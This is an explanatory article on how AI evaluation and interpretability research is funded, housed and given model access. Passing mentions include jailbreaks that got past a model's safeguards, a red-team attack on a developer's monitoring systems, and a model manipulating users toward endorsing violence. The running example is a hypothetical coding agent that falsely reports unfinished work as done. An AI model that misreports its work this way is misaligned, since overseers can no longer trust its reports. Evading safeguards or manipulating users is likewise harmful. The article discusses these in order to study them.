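# Funding and institutional standing of AI evaluation and interpretability research

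## What this research is and which decisions shape it

AI evaluation systematically tests what artificial intelligence systems can do, what they tend to do, and what their safeguards stop them from doing. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Both fields supply evidence about whether an AI system is safe to build or release. Much of that evidence for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on the cooperation of the companies that train them. These developers decide who sees a model before release and how much of it they see, and often have a say in what those people may publish afterwards. Funders, employers and reviewers also make decisions that affect what the public can learn about AI safety.

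### One test and one look inside

In one evaluation task, an AI agent (a language model connected to software tools so that it can run commands and edit files) must write a short program that converts data from one format into another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the agent must work them out from the example files it receives. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes this task in a suite of 170 and puts the time a skilled person takes at 56 minutes. Other tasks range from a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds) to writing custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a trading simulation (8 hours).

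Software scores each attempt, and the researchers reduce the score to a pass or a fail. An agent may pass on one try and fail on the next, so they ran each agent about eight times on each task. Then they fitted a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the average (geometric mean) time of the people who completed the task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers fit h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the inner bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so the agent finishes tasks of length h half the time. The researchers call h the agent's time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which uses a later suite of 228 tasks, gives GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes.

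Whether a task counts as a "one-hour task" depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed real repairs to their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length.

In an example from interpretability research, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the developer Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A test would check only whether the answer is correct. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model reaches it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or has simply memorised the phrase.

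A single artificial neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, which makes it very hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million "features", units that often become active for one recognisable concept. They labelled the features that were active on the Dallas sentence and traced how they influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The model also used a parallel shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

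Those findings described the substitute model, so the researchers then intervened on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found using a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model's reasoning includes a step about Texas, but the example is a hand-picked success. The researchers estimate that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field is still looking for its basic concepts.

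### Who does the work, and what they can see

The Dallas study is first-party research, meaning that a developer's staff examined the developer's own model. The time-horizon study is third-party research because it came from METR, a nonprofit that tests models from several companies.

The two studies also needed different levels of access to the model. The programming chore needed only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading the outputs. The Dallas experiment needed white-box access because the researchers had to inspect the model's internals and, in this case, alter them. The internals are mainly the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values computed while the model handles a particular input). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places grey-box access between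 the two, for arrangements that expose only some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

Opinions differ on how much an outside auditor can do with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that any auditor should have, partly because the results show how the actual system behaves in practice. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly, and fine-tune it (train it further). They also want "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documentation, data and internal test results. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Time also limits what auditors can do. Charnock and colleagues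 note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

It also matters which version of a model outside examiners get, because the checkpoint they test (a version saved at some point in training) may not be the one the public uses. Developers report their tests of a model in a system card, usually at release. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety nonprofit, had tested early versions, could not fine-tune them, and never had the version that OpenAI released. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. METR has published reviews of sections of the risk reports that Anthropic issued in February and August 2026.

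Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Some black-box arrangements let evaluators read it, which can help them tell a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to try. Interpretability researchers instead study the network's internal computation. In the Dallas example, the step through Texas happened inside the network, and the model wrote nothing about it.

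### How the two fields grew

Marginal research is low among an institution's priorities and depends on others for money, access or recognition. Third-party evaluation began as marginal research. In the summer of 2022, Beth Barnes decided to leave OpenAI after three years as a researcher there. She told Time magazine that she felt a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She had also been one of the company's most openly critical employees, and she thought she could push for safety practices more effectively from outside.

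She started alone, with a project at ARC called ARC Evals. An early page on METR's website describes "early-stage, experimental work" by a small team that had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. The team first asked whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and make copies of itself. It later broadened the question to whether models could carry out complex tasks without oversight. In December 2023 the project left ARC and became a separate nonprofit, METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

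Interpretability research developed largely inside the companies that build AI models. In 2020, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues began publishing a series on "circuits" in the web journal Distill. Olah later moved to Anthropic, whose researchers have published since 2021 on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The Dallas study and its companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing*, both appeared there. These researchers' employer paid them and owned the model, so they had both funding and access. Publishing on their own site is quick because they don't have to wait for a journal or conference to accept the work, but it leaves open how researchers elsewhere can check it.

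Governments became involved in AI testing in 2023. In October, President Biden's executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for testing AI systems. In November, the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit declared that developers of the most powerful systems have a responsibility to ensure those systems are safe, including by testing them. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. The available methods were far from adequate to meet this demand. "The evals are not ready," Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, told Time.

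FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the two institutes' first joint pre-release test of a model, published in November 2024. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. When testers used jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, it gave answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The American institute had access to Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement.

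Embedded evaluators are third-party staff who work inside a developer, on its systems and under an agreement with it. The arrangement began in autumn 2026, after some short trials. In March of that year, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weak points. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work there with access like an employee's.

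The evidence is mixed on whether evaluation and interpretability research is still marginal in 2026. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in September that METR had about 35 employees and was short of researchers rather than money. A Reuters report from October, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, relays a concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A field can be well funded and still need others' permission to do its work, so the question needs a separate answer for each kind of dependence. A single study is a convenient place to see them all.

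### Five decisions about one study

Every study depends on decisions about who pays, who employs the researchers, who grants access, who may publish, and who judges the result. For example, a researcher might notice that a new coding agent sometimes reports a task as finished when its program does not work. She wants to know how often this happens, what goes on inside the model when it does, and when in training the behaviour appeared.

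She first needs money to build tasks with checkable outcomes, run the agent on them many times, and pay people to attempt the same tasks. She can then tell whether the false reports occur on easy tasks or only on hard ones. The time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Without a funder, she could still try the agent on a handful of problems and find some striking examples, but she could not reliably estimate how often it makes false reports or compare its results with people's.

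If a funder agrees but no university or independent institute will take the researcher on, she might join the developer instead. Her measurements might be just as good there, or better, because staff often see more than visitors do. But the public would have to rely on the measurements of the company that sells the agent, with no independent ones to compare them to. And if the company ranks her question below the next product launch, she may never get to make the measurements.

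Access is really several permissions, and each one she fails to get costs her something different:

- With black-box access alone she can count false reports but cannot look behind them. Perhaps features inside the model register the failure and the agent reports success anyway. Perhaps nothing inside registers the failure, and the report is an ordinary mistake. The outputs may look identical, and the remedies would probably differ.
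- If the developer withholds earlier checkpoints, she cannot tell which stage of training produced the behaviour.
- If she has to wait for the public release, her findings come too late to affect the decision to release. Charnock and colleagues add that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it is capable of, and that limits on the number of queries may leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

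Even if she gets everything she asked for, the developer may still have the right to remove passages from her report. If it removes the rate, the people who have to decide whether to trust the agent learn only that it "sometimes" misreports its work, which could mean one time in a thousand or one in five. METR's arrangement with Anthropic reduces this problem somewhat. METR may publicly question a redaction, though without revealing what it covers, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

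The last decision, whether to examine the study, belongs to other researchers. If none of them does, nobody knows whether the result depends on her choice of tasks or her way of scoring. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* examined METR's time horizons in this way. It reproduced METR's main chart from METR's data and then fitted its own models. It found that the time a task takes humans is, overall, a good guide to how hard the task is for AI, with a notable kink in the relationship for tasks of roughly 2 to 30 minutes. The examination was possible because METR had released the data. A company that forbids our researcher to publish her data in effect also decides for other researchers that they won't examine her study.

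One party can make several of these decisions. A developer may employ the researcher, own the model and edit her report. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it runs its evaluations and research partly on free model usage that they provide.

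## Finding money for a study

The researcher with the coding agent has to pay people before she can measure anything. Suppose she wants 1,000 hours of attempts by skilled programmers at $100 an hour, and salaries of $150,000 each for herself and an engineer. Her first year would cost $400,000, excluding computing time and university overheads. These prices are made up, but a study like hers probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. She could ask philanthropists, governments, developers, investors or paying customers to fund it, and she would have to describe the same study differently to each.

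### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and its staff usually seek out grantees themselves. One outside analyst counted $28 million in technical safety grants that it had recorded for 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). That leaves about $19 million for testing and $9 million for all other technical safety work, including interpretability. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, repeats the analyst's two figures after an automated check against the original post. The split is only a rough guide because it depends on how one person sorted the grants, but a researcher who wanted to study the coding agent's internals was probably competing for the smaller share that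 year.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is about four-fifths of what the analyst counted for the whole technical field in 2024. Not all of the money pays for evaluation, since Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI as well as running the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Some philanthropists make a few very large grants. The Audacious Project is a group of donors housed at TED, the conference organisation. RAND (2024), a policy research institute, announced in October that the group had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR for Project Canary. The two organisations were to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and run them on each new generation of frontier models before release. Project Canary was one of ten winners that year, alongside a school-meals charity and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation.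 A grant that large lets an established organisation hire for years ahead, but it doesn't help an unaffiliated researcher seeking money for a single study.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offers grants closer to the size she needs. Its call for interpretability research offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, which might cover her study and extend it for a second year.

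Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes smaller grants. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes three for evaluation. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, got $500,000 and Apart Research got $200,000, both to test whether models manipulate people. The EvalEval Coalition got $63,000 for a public dashboard that puts test results from different laboratories into a common format. Founders Pledge paid for the manipulation tests because the European Union's AI Office needed them and lacked the capacity to run them itself. The Office was about to gain powers to enforce rules on frontier models.

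In an earlier test, FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though the model refused when someone asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and, by Founders Pledge's account, cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. Funders understandably like a test that leads a company to change its product. The researcher with the coding agent can't promise a similar result, because she doesn't yet know whether false reports are common.

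### Government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a Challenge Fund, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. According to the institute's *Grants*, applicants first send a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks developing a full application with a sponsor from the institute. Working with a sponsor probably helps people new to such grants. It also lets the institute influence the research question before deciding whether to fund the project.

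Winners receive the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, and in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can pay salaries for a few months while it waits, but a three-person nonprofit may not be able to. A researcher without an institution can't apply at all. Even the largest award would leave our researcher well short of her $400,000.

Public money also depends on politics. Founders Pledge believes that political support for AISI has weakened under the current British government, and it gave a think tank $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Its belief is weak evidence about how likely cuts are, because a funder that has paid for a defence campaign has a reason to think the danger is real. But the grant suggests that at least one philanthropic funder doesn't regard government money as a safe alternative to philanthropy.

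### Sixty awards and £27 million

AISI also leads a larger programme, the Alignment Project. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and it overlaps with evaluation and interpretability. Adding up the project's headline figures gives a misleading total.

In the first round, the AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Most rejections came at the first stage, which only about 13% of applications passed, whereas 59% of the shortlisted proposals received funding.

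The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) allowed one week between the first-stage deadline on 10 September 2025 and the results on 17 September. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a sponsor. If the institute kept to that timetable, an applicant's chances depended mostly on a document that somebody had to judge quickly, along with hundreds of others.

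The size of the awards is harder to establish. AISI describes the £27 million as "total funding available", which may not be the sum awarded, so dividing it by 60 to get £450,000 may not give the average grant. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also describes the £27 million as money to be made available through the fund, with a second round of grants still to come.

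The UK government's *The Alignment Project* puts the fund at £15 million at launch. It later grew to £27 million, so the 60 awards averaged at most £450,000. The true average may be a good deal lower, and would be £250,000 if the awards used only the original £15 million. Single awards could go up to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

Some awards were far smaller. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, gave four projects under the scheme $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If those are Canadian dollars, each award is worth about £90,000.

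One of the four projects is close to the coding-agent study. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing will never observe a failure. If an agent makes no false report in 1,000 independent runs, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 3 in 100,000 through testing alone requires 100,000 clean runs at a hundred times the cost, so a better statistical method could save more money than most grants provide.

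AISI wanted applicants from many fields, including people who had never considered alignment before, and some of them probably sent in long shots, so the 7.5% success rate does not prove that it turned away hundreds of good studies. The 41 proposals that it shortlisted but did not fund are better evidence of unmet need, since the institute had already thought them worth a sponsor's time. Funding those as well, at £250,000 to £450,000 each, would have cost roughly £10 million to £18 million. Their teams may have a long wait for another round. The government anticipated one in its announcement, but AISI says on the project's website that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

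### Developers

OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its fund. The AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. A developer that gives money this way doesn't employ the researchers, and a government body runs the programme.

The developers' joint programme is the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by the same four companies, now manages the fund, which was set up partly to enable independent evaluations.

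In one round, the AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It received over 100 proposals and funded 11, which shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. At most 11% of proposals were funded, a slightly higher rate than in the Alignment Project.

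The coding-agent study, or at least the half that counts false reports, would fit the call for agent evaluations quite well. None of the 11 project titles mentions interpretability, and Apollo Research's grant is for "black box" monitoring of AI agents, though this may simply reflect what the fund asked for. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so a researcher with a broad question about what goes on inside a model should probably try elsewhere.

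Developers also pay for particular pieces of work. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, and puts most of any profit into its public research. Evaluators disagree about whether this kind of income is acceptable. METR takes no money from AI companies, while the consultancy Accenture is taking payment from Anthropic to place evaluators inside the AI company.

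### Investors and customers

In August 2026 the start-up Vals AI raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Vals builds tests of whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, reports in *Series A* (2026) revenue eight times that of all of 2025. The staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during the year, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

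Venture capitalists choose what to fund differently from foundations, because they need a company to be worth much more in a few years, which requires customers. a16z led the investment round in Vals, and its *Investing in Vals* focuses on the two founders and the size of the market for an "independent scorekeeper". According to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, AI laboratories use Vals's tests to see how well their models perform on real work, and businesses use them to decide what to deploy. Both firms own part of Vals and so have a financial reason to praise it, but their account of who wants the product is plausible.

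Part of the coding-agent study would sell rather well here. A bank choosing between two coding agents would like to know which one more often claims to have finished work that it hasn't. The bank has much less reason to pay for an explanation of what happens inside the model, or for a search through old checkpoints to find when the behavior appeared, because it can just buy the other agent. Customers pay for comparisons between products they might use, which excludes most interpretability research, as well as tests of models that nobody outside the developer can buy yet.

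Vals has also begun to test for some dangers. Along with the funding, it announced a cybersecurity benchmark and an "RSI Index", made with the cloud-computing company CoreWeave. RSI normally stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. So investors' money can pay for work on safety, at least where a benchmark also attracts customers or publicity. It is less clear whether investors would keep paying for a benchmark that annoyed the laboratories. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

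### Evaluators' budgets next to developers' budgets

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the American tax authorities for all of 2024. The increase is large, but the roughly fivefold difference doesn't measure growth in METR's annual income, because the commitments are promises that may be spread over several years.

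These amounts are tiny compared with the developers' funding. CNBC notes that the leading laboratories have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. $20 billion, about the least that "tens of billions" can mean, is about 280 times METR's $71 million in commitments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the computing cost of training one frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so METR's commitments would not pay for one training run.

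It is hard to draw conclusions from such a ratio. Developers spend most of their money building models and running them for customers, and testing a model costs far less than building it. The ratio would look just as alarming if evaluators already had all the money they could use. It also leaves out the safety testing that developers pay for themselves and the free model usage they give METR, which doesn't appear in any total of donations.

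It is more useful to compare the price of a particular test with the money available for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a tester who wanted to find out whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell them. One zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

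A set of ten would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model. That is more than the average award from the developers' fund and several times the Challenge Fund's maximum award. When the tester raised the problem with a frontier AI company, the company suggested that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws. Evaluators who want to run this kind of test are short of money, whether or not the field as a whole is.

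### A few funders in many places

Epoch AI lists donations totaling about $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and contract income, and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is somewhat lower. Even so, Epoch would probably have to shrink a lot if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

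Other organisations have longer lists of donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) credits "a diverse group" of supporters with more than $30 million of commitments in 2025. The principal ones are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. These sources partly overlap, because the AI Safety Fund's own donors include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, whose money is also behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with four developers and other foundations. Adding up the totals that different organisations announce can therefore count the same dollar twice, once in a fund's total and again in its grantee's.

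Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable". They worry mainly that small assessors will come to depend on the companies they assess. Dependence on one philanthropist is just as brittle, but it is less worrying in one respect, because a foundation usually has no product that an unfavourable test could damage. A dominant funder can still have a large effect on what the field knows by preferring some questions to others, even if it never interferes with anybody's results. If the 68% figure is roughly right, one foundation's preference for evaluations strongly influenced which technical safety research got done in 2024.

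The case for these funders rests mostly on what they did early on. Coefficient Giving's first listed grant to Epoch AI, nearly $2 million, dates from June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". A review panel of those academics would probably have rejected many of the early proposals. When governments wanted models tested in 2023, a few people already knew how to start, largely because a handful of rich donors had taken the idea seriously when hardly anyone else would.

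Researchers seem to have good reason to be grateful to the early funders, but not to keep relying on so few. Governments, developers and investors all now pay for some evaluation and interpretability research. METR names well over a dozen supporters, including the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI, but it doesn't say how much each gave, so one of them may still provide most of the money.

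METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum post by Beth Barnes that seems to be older, described METR as open to such gifts within limits, such as keeping them below half of its funding. The stricter rule protects METR's independence but excludes many of the people who understand its work best and could afford to support it.

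### What another dollar buys

In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that METR could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying automated monitoring), or about $15 million in total. By August of that year, it had commitments for nearly five times that amount.

Yet Barnes thinks METR's main shortage is of researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* mentions advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At that rate, $71 million would pay one person for about 140 years, or METR's roughly 35 staff for four years, if METR had no other expenses. Another million dollars would cover about two such salaries, but METR would still need time to find the researchers.

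But a shortage of people is partly due to a lack of money. In the same forum post, Barnes called growth of the team METR's "central constraint" and added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, because AI companies were offering such high pay. These companies largely set salaries for experienced researchers, and a nonprofit with more money can come closer to matching them.

The field's gain from a higher salary offer depends on where the new employee worked before. If METR hires someone away from a developer, one more person does third-party work. If it hires someone from FAR.AI, which plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, the extra money mostly moves an evaluator from one nonprofit to another and raises the salary needed to hire the next one.

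Plenty of people also want to enter the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. The shortage Barnes describes is therefore probably of people who can already run a difficult study or supervise others learning to. Money can ease that shortage, but slowly. FAR.AI intends to spend some of its $30 million on more than 20 fellows a year, who will need time before they can lead their own projects.

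METR has had some success with hiring in the meantime. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits strong interest from candidates and generous donors for a run of good hires, some straight out of top doctoral programmes. METR also moved several of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs and hired an experienced chief operating officer. This doesn't contradict Barnes, since an organisation can hire well and still have fewer researchers than it wants. But it suggests that one way to spend money when researchers are scarce is to pay other people to take work off their hands.

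Some research costs don't depend on hiring researchers. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons take people eight hours or less, and frontier models had completed many of them by late 2025, so METR began to build longer ones. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If three skilled people each attempt a 200-hour task at $100 an hour, a single task costs $60,000, and a suite of 50 costs $3 million. An evaluator can buy those hours from contractors, just as it can buy computing time or zero-days. Someone still has to design the tasks and interpret the results, so an extra dollar is worth most to a team that already has such a person but can't afford the rest of the study. The researcher with the coding agent is in roughly that position.

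## Choosing where the work is based

A researcher needs an employer because many funders pay only institutions and somebody has to supply the computers. The employer could be a university, a nonprofit, a commercial firm, a government institute or an AI developer. The choice affects the researcher's salary, which models they can examine from the inside, and who can stop them from publishing. Researchers outside a developer can most easily examine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

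| Home | Pay and computing | Closeness to frontier models | Freedom to publish | Career rewards | What can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Lowest pay; few machines of its own, some shared ones | Full view of open-weight models; only the outputs of closed ones | Greatest | Papers, doctorates, tenure | A grant runs out or a student graduates |
| Nonprofit | Good pay at the richest; bought or donated computing | Whatever a developer agrees to | Wide for public models, narrower under an agreement | Reputation, influence on companies and governments | Funders, developers or key staff withdraw |
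| Commercial firm | High pay, often with shares; investors' money buys computing | Open-weight models and customers' models | Managers and customers decide | Shares, a successful product | Customers lose interest or a larger company buys the firm |
| Government institute | Pay below industry's; ample computing in Britain, a small budget in the US | Pre-release access where developers volunteer it | Officials can restrict it | Influence on policy, some papers | Budget cuts or a change of political priorities |
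| Developer | Highest pay, usually with shares; most computing, but product teams want it too | Unreleased models, checkpoints and internals | The company reviews papers first | Promotion, shares, influence on a release | Reorganisation, a new strategy or dismissal |

The rows are ordered roughly from least to most access to a frontier model. Freedom to publish tends to fall as access rises, mostly because whoever controls a model can set conditions on access to it.

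### Universities

University researchers can usually choose their own questions and publish the answers without their employer's permission. They also have to publish, because doctorates, jobs and tenure depend on it. But they lack computing power, which hurts interpretability research more than black-box testing because interpretability researchers have to run the model themselves, while black-box testers can pay the developer for its outputs.

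The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least eleven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few research groups can reserve that much equipment for one person's experiment.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets them share it. David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston leads the project, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher writes a short program on her own computer specifying which activations to read or change. The software sends it to NDIF's servers, where a copy of the model is already running. The servers apply her changes as the model processes her text, then return the values she asked for. Other researchers can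 use the same copy, so nobody has to pay for a private one.

With this service, a doctoral student could intervene on a large model much as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California, though training 30 million features first would be much harder. But NDIF can host only models whose weights its staff can obtain. Our researcher could find out whether an open-weight coding agent represents its own failures internally, but would still have to guess whether the commercial agent does.

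University research is also slow. A doctorate takes several years, during which developers may replace their frontier models several times. A student who studies one agent may finish long after people have stopped using it, so universities are probably better suited to questions about methods, or about behaviour that persists from one model to the next.

### Nonprofits and commercial firms

METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, which shows that a nonprofit can pay far more than a university. It has no model to sell, and it generally doesn't need permission to publish what it learns from public models. It does need an invitation to study unreleased ones. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A nonprofit can therefore have a study cut short even if it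 has several years' funding in the bank.

Unlike a university, a nonprofit doesn't award doctorates or tenure, so its staff's careers depend on the reputation of their reports. That probably matters little to someone who can return to a well-paid job at a developer, but more to someone who hopes to become a professor.

Goodfire is a San Francisco start-up trying to make a business of interpretability. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Its earlier funding announcement, *announcing our 50m series a*, describes a team that includes people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

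Goodfire has looked for customers who, unlike the bank choosing between coding agents, need to know what happens inside a model. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) describes two lines of work. The first is scientific discovery, with partners such as the Mayo Clinic. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente built from epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) and identified a new class of possible indicators of Alzheimer's disease. The second line of work is changing a model's behaviour by retraining specific internal parts.

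The coding-agent study would fit the second line fairly well, since a developer might pay for a way to stop false reports, but it has no obvious place in the first. If hospitals turn out to be better customers than AI developers, Goodfire's managers will have good reason to move researchers towards medicine, and the company could thrive while doing less work on safety.

A takeover could also change what a company studies. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a report from The Information that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in summer 2026. A senior OpenAI executive reportedly suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. The two sides did not agree on an acquisition, reportedly because Goodfire's managers thought that selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. The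 report relies on unnamed sources, so the price in particular is uncertain.

If the sale had gone through, other developers would have had an obvious reason to keep Goodfire away from their unreleased models. Goodfire already has ties to two competitors. According to the same account, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI.

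### Government institutes

Britain's institute is now a much better place to work than the American one, at least for somebody who wants to publish.

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its research covers cyberattacks, safeguards, human influence and whether systems behave as intended. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of the 2025–26 annual report from DSIT, its parent ministry. The government promised another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for this money, which would last a little under two years at the current rate.

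Most of the AI Security Institute's job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its recruitment notice *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). At the top level, a "technical allowance" added to civil-service pay makes up nearly half the salary, and the total is still well under half of METR's highest advertised figure. The institute also offers opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure". Recruits need security clearance and should normally have lived in Britain for five years, which rules out many foreign researchers.

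The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

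Comparisons with Britain depend on whether one counts a government loan that raises the American budget to about $15 million for the year. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about an eighth of Britain's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it and finds that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

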